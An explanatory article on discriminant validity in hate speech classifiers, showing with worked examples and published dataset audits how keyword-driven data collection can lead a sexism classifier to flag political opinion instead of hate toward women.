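# Divergent validity in hate speech classifiers: when a model trained to detect hate toward one group detects something else

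## What a hate speech classifier measures, and what divergent validity asks of it

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, is hateful. Platforms use classifiers to remove posts or to queue them for human moderators. Researchers use them to count hateful texts in collections too large to read. Some classifiers detect hate of every kind, while others detect hate toward a single group, such as women, Muslims or immigrants.

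Divergent validity, a requirement psychologists developed for mental tests in the 1950s, means that a test does not capture things it is not meant to measure. A classifier for hate toward women has divergent validity if it responds to that hate and not to other features that tend to appear in the same posts, such as a topic, a dialect or a political opinion.

### How a classifier is made

Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) followed the usual sequence when they built a widely used sexism dataset for a public competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. They first defined sexist content as any abuse, implicit or explicit, directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another attribute (Black women or Muslim women, for example).

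Kirk and colleagues then collected posts from 24 Reddit forums where they expected to find sexism, and from Gab, a social network that aims to protect free speech, including far-right speech. A random sample would have contained very little sexism, because abuse may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of what people write online. They selected 20,000 posts using sexist keywords, ordinary words such as "she" and "girl", and the scores of existing toxicity detectors. Three trained annotators, all women, labelled each post according to written guidelines, and experts settled disagreements. About 24% of the posts were labelled sexist.

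Of the labelled posts, 14,000 were used for training, 2,000 for adjusting the models and 4,000 for the final test. During training, a language model produces a number for each post, and the training procedure changes the model's weights to shrink the difference between that number and the human label. After thousands of these changes, the model can give a new post a score, typically between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the classifier chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every post that scores above it. With a higher threshold, the program usually flags fewer harmless posts but misses more hateful ones.

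An LLM classifier skips the training step. Instead, the researcher prompts a general-purpose large language model to label the post. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four such models a prompt that specified what to detect, listed the permitted labels, and asked for a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a written reason. Researchers use human labels only to check the output, and they typically accept an LLM classifier once its labels agree well enough with those of people. What the model labels as hate depends on the wording of the prompt and on what it learned in its general training, which the researcher usually cannot inspect.

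Three figures summarise how well either type of classifier agrees with the human labels. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful toward women. A classifier flags 120 posts, and 80 of those are hateful. The other 40 are false positives, harmless posts that it flagged, and the 20 hateful posts it let through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged: 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

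F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, which limits what a classifier can gain by flagging everything. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, include that case as a baseline for OLID, their dataset of offensive tweets. Flagging every tweet gives a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.28 and an F1 of 0.44. Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is a more lenient measure. It is 94% in the invented example, and a program that flagged nothing would still reach 90%. The best baseline model of Kirk and colleagues had an F1 of 0.82, averaged over the sexist and the non-sexist posts.

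### The classifier as a measuring instrument

All of these figures compare a classifier's output with human labels, but they don't show what in the posts the classifier responds to. To study that, researchers have turned to measurement theory. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) count classifiers as measuring instruments, alongside annotation guidelines and scoring rules. On this view, one can ask whether the output of a classifier for hate toward women depends on that hate or on something else in the posts.

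Hate toward women is a construct, which means that people cannot observe it directly and must infer it from what they can observe. The idea comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". With a classifier, the attribute belongs to a text. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. They wrote that the question of construct validity arises whenever no single standard is fully adequate to define the quality being measured. This is true of hate speech, since the human labels are themselves judgements under one definition among many.

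Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) X could measure proneness to anxiety, or it could measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at that news. X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fellow students, which fits the anxiety reading. If X measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class, vocational aims and values, but those correlations are negligible. The negligible correlations are as important to the argument as the substantial ones, because they rule out the ambition reading.

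Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named each kind of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between a measure and other, independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not capture constructs it is not meant to capture. They pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests from which it was supposed to differ. They cited a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in a 1936 study. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly (0.31 to 0.48) with the subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. The data therefore gave no reason to think the test measured a separate social intelligence.

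"Divergent validity" is another name for discriminant validity, where "discriminant" has nothing to do with discrimination against people. The scale-development primer *We Can Do Better* uses the two terms interchangeably. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, reviewed three journals of organisational research and found that some authors used the term for a property of a measure, while others used it to mean that two constructs are empirically distinguishable. Rönkkö and Cho argue for the first meaning, which is the useful one for classifiers. Misogyny and opposition to the political left are different things however often they occur together in a dataset, so we need to test whether a given classifier tells them apart.

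How hard the test is to pass depends on the rival construct. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a new depression questionnaire, which should correlate more with an established depression inventory than with a test of English. Almost any sensible questionnaire would pass that test. Anxiety is a much harder rival, because depression and anxiety often occur in the same people. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses this pair to explain the problem to a machine learning audience. A tool for diagnosing depression might be picking out people with anxiety or chronic pain, for whom a different treatment may be best. *ALIGNS* (2025) used a language model to compare the content of 31 questionnaire items on anxiety with that of 35 on depression. The average correlation was 0.75 among the anxiety items, 0.78 among the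 depression items, and 0.68 between anxiety and depression items. These correlations are based on the model's representations of the items, and patients' answers might correlate differently, but some of the items are clearly similar in meaning, such as "I felt indecisive" (anxiety) and "I had trouble making decisions" (depression).

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this framework to fairness in computational systems. They argued that many of the harms discussed in that literature come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system operationalises it (turns it into something it can compute). Their rule for discriminant validity is that measurements of two constructs should correlate only as far as the constructs themselves are related. A correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a measure is invalid, and the absence of one can also suggest a problem.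 One of their examples is a group of models that American health systems use to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care. The models predict future costs as a stand-in for need. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest the opposite pattern. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, so the model was partly measuring access.

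The nearest example for text comes from Wallach and colleagues. Someone who measures how often a system produces text that demeans social groups should compare the results with measurements of text that is merely hostile or negative. Some overlap is natural, since demeaning text is often hostile, but if the two sets of measurements nearly coincide, the instrument may be detecting hostility rather than demeaning content. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) reports a similar check on an LLM classifier that sorts parliamentary speeches into hostile sexism and benevolent sexism. A separate sentiment detection program rated both kinds as mostly negative, so negativity could not have distinguished them. However, the check covered only the 886 speeches already classed as sexist. Testing whether the label "sexist" itself follows a negative tone would require the other speeches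 as well.

### Targets in the definition, in the design and in the data

A hate speech classifier can end up measuring a rival construct because of who is targeted by the hate in its data. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024), a review of 492 datasets, distinguishes three kinds of target. A conceptualised target is a group, or an attribute such as gender or religion, that a dataset's creators name in their definition of hate. An operationalised target is one that they search for when collecting posts, ask annotators to label or single out in their analysis. A detected target is one that appears in the finished dataset, whether or not they intended it.

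The targets named in a definition of hate, those covered by the labelling and those present in the finished dataset can differ. Yu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who includes race, gender and religion in the definition but collects and labels only hate about gender. The finished dataset nevertheless includes attacks on people for their political ideology. Political ideology is then a non-conceptualised target, meaning one that appears in the data but not in the definition. Even a careful dataset contains such material. Kirk and colleagues' annotators marked 2,098 of the 15,146 posts they judged not sexist as abuse aimed mainly at some other group. That dataset at least records this abuse, and it classes the posts as non-sexist.

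Yu and colleagues give a one-sentence example that connects targets with divergent validity. They write that a classifier that claims to detect hate toward women "may in practice detect opposition to left-wing ideology", because the two may be correlated in the dataset. If so, anyone who used it to moderate a platform would be censoring political views when the aim was to prevent harm. The example illustrates what non-conceptualised targets could lead to. Yu and colleagues found such targets when they audited the contents of 15 datasets, but they did not train a classifier on any of these datasets or test one for this fault.

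The illustration also involves two separate substitutions. In the first, the classifier responds to hate toward people for their politics when it should respond to hate toward women. In the second, it responds to opposition rather than hate, and flags people who simply disagree with the left. The first could happen without the second, in which case the classifier would still be flagging abuse, though of the wrong kind, and the worry about censorship would be much weaker.

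### Low accuracy, unequal accuracy and the wrong construct

People often confuse three complaints about classifiers. The simplest is that the classifier is inaccurate, for example because it misses sarcasm or misreads misspelled words. Precision, recall and F1 measure this.

A classifier can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes on posts about some groups than others. The four LLM classifiers that Wang and Song tested all scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on hateful and harmless posts. Yet one of them missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Such a classifier lacks measurement invariance, which means it doesn't apply the same criterion to every group.

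A classifier that measures the wrong construct can do well on both counts. Suppose the 1,000 posts from before come from an online community where people who hate women also tend to attack the left. Of the 100 posts that are hateful toward women, 80 also attack left-wing politics, as do 40 of the 900 harmless ones. A program that responds only to attacks on left-wing politics would flag 120 posts, 80 of them hateful. Its precision would be 0.67, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.73, the same as the earlier classifier's, so these figures could not distinguish the two. If the political attacks were spread evenly over hate toward Black women and hate toward white women, recall would also be the same for both, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem. Testing the program on posts where misogyny and attacks on the left do not tend to occur together would reveal it.

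Coston points out that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. Developers often respond to unequal accuracy by retraining the model with a penalty for the disparity, though this remedy is disputed. But if the model predicts something other than what they intended, Coston argues, they have to revisit how they framed the problem and chose the data, and may have to ask whether the task suits prediction at all.

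### Why the stated definition matters

Whether a classifier has captured the wrong thing depends on what its makers said it should detect. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions", and these distinctions differ between hate speech datasets. For example, Yu and colleagues found political affiliation among the intended targets of 92 of their 492 datasets, or 19%. *KOLD* (2022), a dataset of Korean comments, treats it as one of the group characteristics that hate speech can target, and includes 316 offensive comments about conservatives. *BanTH* (2024), a dataset of Bangla in Latin script, has a category for statements that marginalise, threaten or incite violence against people because of their political affiliation or ideology.

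So a model trained on either dataset is correct to flag a threat against a party's supporters. If a product sold as a detector of hate toward women did the same, that would count against its divergent validity. Sometimes the definition changes within one line of work. In OLID, Zampieri and colleagues listed political affiliation among the attributes that make people a group, and noted that many insults aimed at groups are commonly understood as hate speech. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a later competition that used the OLID scheme, omits political affiliation from the list but keeps the closing phrase "or other common characteristic". Whether an insult to conservatives belongs in that category therefore depends on how one reads the phrase.

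The definitions in OLID, *KOLD* and *BanTH* all require something more than political disagreement, such as an insult, a threat or an incitement. A post that only argues against a party's programme doesn't meet them, so a classifier that flagged it would be wrong, even if the classifier was meant to cover hate based on political affiliation.

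## How a correlated target can take over a classifier

A classifier can end up measuring a correlated construct without anyone making an obvious mistake. Researchers look for posts where they expect to find hate, so the hate in their dataset becomes correlated with a topic or a political camp. Annotators label each post as hateful or not, without recording who the target is. Training increases the weight of any feature that predicts the label, and the classifier then scores well on a test set from the same collection.

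### Searching for hate also selects a topic

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label a representative sample of the tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, counting only attacks on protected groups such as those defined by race, religion or gender. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues studied the same day's tweets but also counted attacks on political groups, and found that 0.7% were hateful. At the lower rate, a researcher would have to pay people to label about 138,000 posts to find 400 hateful ones, and many more to find 400 that were hateful toward women.

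Few researchers collect posts without looking for abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, found that an average of 36.7% of the content in 63 public datasets was abusive. In two of the datasets, whose creators had not looked for abuse, the figure was about 1%. Other researchers had selected posts by period, community, author or keyword. People write the keyword lists by hand, and *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) points out that this may limit a collection to the topics and words they remember.

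The searches are often political. Zampieri and colleagues collected half of OLID by searching for terms such as "MAGA", "antifa", "liberals" and "gun control", because political tweets tend to contain more offensive content. In *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) built HatEval, a dataset on hate toward women and immigrants. They monitored the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the past tweets of known haters, and searched for words and hashtags. One of the most frequent hashtags was #buildthatwall, a slogan of people who wanted a wall on the US border with Mexico. A hateful tweet that uses it approvingly also takes a side in American politics.

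The clearest case for hate toward women is the dataset from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Its search terms included "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "gamergate" (a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry) and "sjw" (short for "social justice warrior", a mocking name for progressives). Such terms are likely to find posts that combine hostility to women with hostility to feminism or the left, and they will miss hateful posts that use other words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a dataset collected without filtering for hate words. For every 100 hateful posts that contained a word from a standard list, the dataset had about 15 hateful posts that contained none.

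Vidgen and Derczynski also report that researchers have collected more data from far-right than from far-left communities. They infer from this imbalance that most hate speech classifiers pick up right-wing styles of discourse along with the core features of hate, but they did not test any classifiers for it.

### One label for every target

A post might insult a politician both as a woman and as a socialist. If an annotator labels it hateful, the training procedure receives only the text and the number 1, neither of which shows which insult prompted the label.

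The HatEval data have three labels per tweet: whether it is hateful toward women or immigrants, whether the target is an individual or a group, and whether the tweet is aggressive. No label records which of the two groups the hate is aimed at. This omission is common. Yu and colleagues found that seven of the 15 datasets they examined closely named targets in the definition of hate but did not label them. The annotators' instructions often mentioned the targets, but the annotators chose only between hateful and not hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because of cost and because many applications need only a yes or a no.

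The topic of a post can also influence the label directly. Waseem and Hovy included the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, in their search because it often attracts sexist tweets about the female contestants. They asked an outside annotator to review their labels. Most of the disagreements were about sexism, often in tweets that made little sense out of context. One tweet with the show's hashtag complained about horrible lemon tarts. Waseem and Hovy had labelled it sexist, but the outside annotator disagreed.

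### What training does with the correlation

In an invented example, a team collects 1,000 posts to train a classifier for hate toward women. Here, "political" means opposing left-wing ideology, and "harmless" means not hateful toward women. The last column describes the posts the classifier will classify once it is in use.

| Type of post | Training set | Posts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and political | 360 | 30 |
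| Hateful, not political | 40 | 70 |
| Harmless but political | 60 | 1,980 |
| Harmless, not political | 540 | 7,920 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The rule "flag every political post" ignores hate toward women. On the training set it flags 420 posts, of which 360 are hateful. It has 90% accuracy, 86% precision, 90% recall and an F1 of 88%, but it misclassifies all 60 harmless political posts and all 40 hateful posts that are not political.

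A training procedure can arrive at this rule by simple arithmetic. In logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier, every feature of a post has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the features it finds (plus a constant) and converts the sum into a score p between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. For each feature, the procedure computes

sum of (p − y) over all posts with that feature

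and moves the weight in the opposite direction, in proportion to the sum. At the start, all weights are zero and every post scores 0.5. The 360 hateful political posts each contribute −0.5 and the 60 harmless ones +0.5, which gives −150, so the weight of "political" rises.

Suppose a sexist slur appears in 80 of the hateful posts and five of the harmless ones. Its sum is −37.5, so its weight rises only a quarter as much. The slur is the more reliable sign, since 94% of the posts that contain it are hateful, compared with 86% of the political posts. But it is much less common, and the size of the first step depends on both how many posts contain the feature and how reliable it is.

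If "political" were the only feature, training would end with a score of 0.86 for every political post and 0.07 for every other post. With a threshold of 0.5, those scores produce the rule above. A real model has many more features, and training continues as long as it can reduce the remaining errors. The political shortcut misclassifies only 100 of the 1,000 posts. If those posts contain clear signs of hate toward women, or of its absence, the model may learn them and rely less on politics. But hate toward women takes many forms, and some may appear in only a few posts. The correlation therefore makes substitution possible but not inevitable.

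Waseem and Hovy's dataset provides a real case of a search term leading to a misplaced weight. They trained a logistic regression on sequences of up to four characters and listed the ones that counted most toward sexism. "Kat", the name of a contestant on *My Kitchen Rules*, came fifth, ahead of the first four letters of "bitch". The show's hashtag was the third most frequent term in the sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy attributed the prominence of the show's viewers in that class to sampling, and Wiegand and colleagues later found that words about football were also tied to abuse in the same data. In these cases a topic became a sign of hate, but whether a political opinion does the same has to be tested separately.

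### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the problem

Researchers usually set aside part of the collected posts for testing. Waseem and Hovy used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the tweets into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.74. Tweets about the cooking show would normally be spread over all ten parts, so giving weight to a contestant's name could help the classifier as much in testing as in training. In HatEval, about 10% of the tweets first annotated were hateful, and Basile and colleagues raised the share to around 42% in both the training and test sets.

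In the invented example, the political rule would again score an F1 of about 88% on a random test set from the same 1,000 posts. In use, however, it flags 2,010 posts, of which only 30 are hateful. Its precision is 1.5% and its recall is 30%.

Part of that collapse happens because hate is much rarer in use than in the training set, and this part would happen even if the classifier ignored politics. A second classifier might respond to hate toward women, but imperfectly, finding 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones, whatever their politics. On the training set, its figures would be the same as the political rule's. In use, it would flag 90 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones, so its precision would also drop, to 8.3%, while its recall would stay at 90%. Low precision in use is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the wrong thing.

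Results from real platforms need the same caution. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested models using average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The models averaged 40% on academic datasets but 9.4% on representative tweets. Average precision falls when hate becomes rarer, even if a model separates hateful from harmless posts just as well, so the rarity of hate could account for some of the gap. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues examined the errors themselves and found that 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not aimed at a protected group. Offensive language of this kind is the best-documented correlated construct at platform scale.

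A skewed sample cannot mislead LLM classifiers in this way, though they may have learned similar associations from their general training. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, found much of the hate only by also flagging many harmless tweets.

### Real correlation and substitution

People who are hostile to women may oppose the left more often than other people do. If so, the classifier's flags should correlate with political opinion to some degree. Under Jacobs and Wallach's rule, two measurements may correlate only to the extent that the things they measure do.

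The posts used here were constructed to have such a correlation. Of the hateful posts, 30% are political, compared with 20% of the harmless ones. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 hateful posts, so 30% of its flags would fall on political posts, although these make up only about 20% of the total. That excess would not prove political bias.

But the real correlation is much weaker than the one in the training set, where 90% of the hateful posts but only 10% of the harmless ones were political. There, learning that a post was political raised the probability of hate from 40% to 86%. In use, it raises the probability from 1% to 1.5%. A classifier that weighted political opinion by its actual value as evidence would give it almost no weight. This classifier gives it a large weight because of how the team collected its posts.

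A survey might find that people with sexist attitudes also tend to oppose the left, but the classifier has to judge individual posts. A man who holds both views may write one post that insults women and another that complains about taxes, and the survey result would not make the second post hateful.

What separates a real correlation from a substitution is how the classifier handles posts in which hate and politics come apart. These are the harmless political posts and the hateful posts that are not political. If the classifier responds only to hate toward women, then among harmless posts it should flag the political ones as often as the others:

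P(flag | harmless, political) = P(flag | harmless, not political)

The classifier should also flag political and non-political posts at the same rate when the posts are hateful. The imperfect classifier passes, because it flags 10% of both kinds of harmless post and 90% of both kinds of hateful post. The political rule fails, because it flags every political post and no others, whether they are hateful or not. With real data the rates will seldom match exactly, and a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is detecting politics. For example, political posts may contain cruder language, which would make the hateful ones easier to recognise.

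The comparison needs enough harmless political posts and enough hateful nonpolitical posts, but a targeted search tends to leave both out. A random test set of 100 posts from the invented training data would contain about six of the former and four of the latter.

### When a small share of unlisted targets matters

In the invented training set, 90% of the hateful posts involve politics. Real shares are much lower for targets that a dataset's creators did not list. Yu and colleagues found that a single such category accounted for 1% to 16% of the posts labelled hateful. Whether a share of that size harms the classifier depends on how common the same material is among the harmless posts.

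In another invented set of 1,000 posts, 400 are labeled "hateful". If the upper figure of 16% applies, 64 of these are political. If 16% of the 600 harmless posts are political too, that adds 96 political posts, so 40% of all political posts are hateful. This matches the share of hateful posts in the whole set, so the feature on its own doesn't help predict the label, and training is unlikely to give it much weight.

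If none of the harmless posts in the training set are political, every political post in it is hateful. A rule based on politics alone would find only 16% of the hateful posts, so politics can't replace hate toward women as the main signal. But an otherwise sound classifier could also learn to flag political posts, and nothing in the training data would count against it. Among the 10,000 posts in use, such a classifier could flag all 1,980 harmless political posts while still finding most of the hate toward women. A small share of unlisted targets can thus cause most of the feared harm to political speech, and recall would not reveal it.

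The opposite correlation causes a different error. If half of the harmless posts are political, only 18% of political posts are hateful, compared with 40% of posts overall. A classifier may then treat politics as a sign that a post is harmless and miss hateful political posts.

Labelling rules can determine whether a dataset associates political attacks with the hateful or the non-hateful label. In HatEval, hate toward men, or any group other than women and immigrants, counted as not hateful, according to *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models* (2020). An attack on socialists that did not involve women or immigrants would therefore be labelled not hateful, though it could count as hateful under a broader definition. Basile and colleagues also chose polarised hashtags partly so that the data would reflect the difference between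 hate and political stance. That should help a classifier tell them apart if enough of the tweets found this way take a side without being hateful.

About 33% of all tweets in OLID are offensive. Among tweets that Zampieri and colleagues found with political search terms, the share is 38% for "liberals", 28% for "MAGA", 27% for "antifa" and 23% for "conservatives". Political tweets therefore appear under both labels, and none of these shares is close to the 86% in the invented example. These figures would give a classifier only a weak basis for associating "liberals" with offence. The corresponding shares are unknown for the datasets that Yu and colleagues examined, because they counted targets only among the posts labelled hateful.

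## Audits of training datasets: targets nobody listed

Yu and colleagues found the range of 1% to 16% for unlisted targets by searching the posts directly, but most of their review dealt with papers. In early 2022 they ran keyword queries on three academic databases and found 2,533 papers. Three reviewers screened the titles, then the abstracts, and kept 341 papers that introduced new datasets of hateful communication. Together, these papers introduced 492 datasets, all published by March 2022.

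Of these datasets, 314 (64%) had at least one named target. Race was the most common (38% of all datasets), followed by gender (35%) and religion (32%). The other 178 dealt with hate in general. The reviewers often found it hard to tell whether a group was part of a paper's definition or had only been used in searching or labelling, so for the large sample they merged conceptualised and operationalised targets.

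Most of these datasets would be hard for an outsider to audit. Their creators explained how they collected the posts for only 170 of them, and Yu and colleagues could obtain 230, fewer than half.

### What 15 datasets contained

Yu and colleagues looked more closely at 15 widely cited English datasets that were easy to obtain. Three researchers independently read the accompanying papers, noted which targets each paper defined and which were built into the dataset, and discussed their differences until they agreed. The two sets of targets matched in only three datasets. Seven datasets had targets that were named in the paper but not labelled in the data. Three more had neither, because they were made to study abuse or toxicity in general.

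In the remaining two datasets, the authors labelled more targets than they had defined. Bretschneider and Peters, for example, set out in 2017 to study hate toward foreigners, but found discussions about politicians in their data and added politicians as a labelled target. This was good practice, since later users know the material is there. It also means a target can count as listed in the audit even though nobody planned to collect it.

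Yu and colleagues then searched the posts with a dictionary of keywords in 11 categories: age, body, class, disability, gender, nationality, organisations, politics, race, religion and sexuality. They built the dictionary around 51 terms that other researchers had picked from Hatebase, an online collection of hate terms contributed by users, and added words from other papers. If a post contained a keyword, they counted the keyword's category as a detected target. They report results only for posts that the datasets' creators had labelled hateful.

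| Dataset | Political keyword | Gender keyword | No keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (Zampieri and colleagues) | 29% | 7% | 56% |
| Gao and Huang | 16% | 6% | 46% |
| HatEval (Basile and colleagues) | 8% | 42% | 29% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 5% | 39% | 54% |
| Jha and Mamidi | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| All 15 datasets | 7% | 22% | 35% |

OLID has the highest political share, at 29%, but politics is a listed target there because Zampieri and colleagues named political affiliation in their definition. Yu and colleagues appear to treat it as listed too, since they give 16% as the maximum share for any unlisted category. That maximum is the share for politics in the dataset Gao and Huang built for *Detecting online hate speech using context aware models* (2017), since no other category in any of the 15 datasets has a share of 16%. Politics is also outside the stated scope of HatEval, which covers hate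 toward women and immigrants, and of Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which they labelled for sexism and racism.

The leading example concerns hate toward women, and the political shares are small in the datasets with the most gender-related hate: 8% in HatEval, 5% in Waseem and Hovy's data, and 4% in the tweets Jha and Mamidi collected for *When does a compliment become sexist?* (2017). Shares this small could still cause the harm described earlier if the harmless posts contained hardly any politics, but the audit has no figures for those posts.

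The shares also can't show how often the two kinds of hostility appear in the same post. In each dataset, the shares add up to about 100% when posts without a keyword are included, and Yu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for posts with both a gender keyword and a political one. A dataset in which every political attack also attacks women would be more worrying than one in which no post does both, but the two could have the same row in the table.

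Yu and colleagues also noticed that datasets contained more of the intended targets when their creators had labelled those targets. They suspect that labelling keeps everyone aware of the targets throughout the work. They may be right, but only a few datasets support the pattern, and a narrow scope could also explain it. Jha and Mamidi's data, for example, consist entirely of sexist tweets, which makes the target easy both to label and to find.

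### How far the keyword counts can be trusted

Yu and colleagues checked the dictionary by reading 33 posts, three for each category, including politics, and found that it had identified the correct target in 21. They report an average precision of 68%, but 21 out of 33 is 64%, and averaging over categories gives the same figure because each has three posts. The uncertainty from so few posts is larger than this discrepancy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%.

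Age and body had the lowest precision, which is easy to understand because "kids" and "baby" count as age keywords, and "pig" and "whale" as body keywords. The other nine categories had a precision of at most 78% in this sample (21 of 27 posts), and only if all six age and body posts were wrong.

The political keywords matter most here, but several, including "government", "president", "racist" and "scammer", are poor indicators of hate on political grounds. A tweet that urges the president to deport all immigrants would count as political, though its target is immigrants. "Libtard", an insult for liberals, appears under both politics and disability. The dictionary lists "feminist" under politics and "feminazi" under gender, so it splits attacks on feminists between the two categories. In a dataset like Waseem and Hovy's, part of the 5% could be hostility that many people would call hate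 toward women.

Yu and colleagues say they took the keywords for politics and organisations from the paper that introduced OLID. This may also have given OLID an advantage, because a dictionary based on one dataset's vocabulary will tend to find more matches in that dataset than in others.

The check covered only posts with a keyword, so it could not measure recall, the share of actual targets that the dictionary finds. Datasets with a known target give some idea of it. All of Jha and Mamidi's tweets are supposed to be sexist, but 36% contain no keyword. Among the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled sexist or racist, 54% contain none. The gender list, for example, has "women" and "girls" but not "wife" or "she". Some posts without a keyword may be mislabelled, but the dictionary probably misses a third or more of the targets in such data.

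The two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. The correct detections are equal to the detected share times the precision, and also to the true share times the recall, so

true share = detected share × precision / recall

If the 64% precision also holds for politics, Gao and Huang's 16% would correspond to a true share of 10% at perfect recall, 17% at 60% recall, and 26% at 40% recall. The audit shows that widely used datasets contain unlisted targets, but its percentages are too uncertain to rank the datasets or to predict what a classifier trained on one would do.

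### Where the posts come from

Two reviews of how researchers build datasets help explain how unlisted material gets in. In their 2020 review, Vidgen and Derczynski warned that oversampling far-right communities teaches classifiers a right-wing style. They were most concerned that such a classifier may give a false picture of political dialogue when applied to left-wing communities.

The strength of this effect depends on how much of the data is from the far right. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets found up to February 2025. Only four came from Gab and one from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, while 70 came from Twitter (now X). If right-wing style is widespread in training data, most of it must have come from searches of general platforms by keyword or account. Keyword search was the most common method, used for 73 datasets, and researchers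 collected the posts of selected users for 25.

Collecting posts from chosen users can tie a label to those users' writing styles. Wiegand and colleagues, cited by Vidgen and Derczynski, found that two people had written 70% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data and one person had written 99% of the racist ones. A model trained on these tweets could do well by recognising those three people. Any political opinions or favourite topics they expressed would also correlate with the label, and a search for target keywords would reveal only some of them.

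Missing documentation makes such problems hard to trace, because without a definition of hate nobody can tell whether a target in the data was intended. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed annotation guidelines for 16 of their 63 datasets, a summary for another 20, and nothing for the other 27. Five years later, Wang and colleagues found no definition of hate for 23 of their 135 datasets (17%).

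Wang and colleagues doubt that a complete definition of hate speech is possible. They argue that every definition reflects what its writers consider important, and that researchers should record those choices instead of trying to agree on one framework. They therefore read the findings of Yu and colleagues as a gap between what dataset creators intended and what they produced. This seems right for divergent validity, which requires a stated construct but not a universal one. A dataset of hate toward women can reasonably exclude political hate, as long as its creators say so and check how much political hate the data still contains.

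Gaps in coverage can also lead to missed hate. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate in a random day of tweets with the targets that Yu and colleagues had found in the literature. In two-thirds of their 12 samples (eight by language and four by country), political hate's share of the actual hate exceeded its share of attention in datasets. Models performed better when the studied targets matched the actual ones more closely (a correlation of 0.76), but more training data was not associated with better performance.

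In 10 of the 12 samples, politics was over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best model failed to rank in its top 1%. This counts against the idea that the models generally treat attacks on political groups as the main sign of hate, since politics would then be under-represented among the missed tweets. The result is weaker evidence about a classifier built only for hate toward women, because these models were meant to detect hate of every kind and samples contained as few as 31 hateful tweets. It also doesn't show how the models treat harmless political opinions.

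### Labelling the harmless posts too

With a newer dataset, researchers can compare targets in harmful and harmless posts. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) combined five existing English datasets for *Something Just Like TRuST* and had six trained students relabel 11,498 posts. The students recorded which social group each post was about, even if the post was harmless, and then whether it was toxic. Toxicity here covers hate speech, other abusive language and sexual harassment.

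| Group the post is about | Posts | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 723 | 75% |
| Politics | 1,281 | 63% |
| Women | 492 | 51% |
| No group | 4,121 | 38% |
| Disability | 412 | 30% |
| All posts | 11,498 | 48% |

Of the posts about women, 51% are toxic, which is close to the overall rate, so that topic barely helps predict toxicity. Politics is a better predictor. Political posts make up about 15% of the toxic posts but only 8% of the others, so giving some weight to politics could help a classifier trained on this collection. The association is much weaker than in the invented training set above, where 86% of political posts were hateful compared with 40% of all posts.

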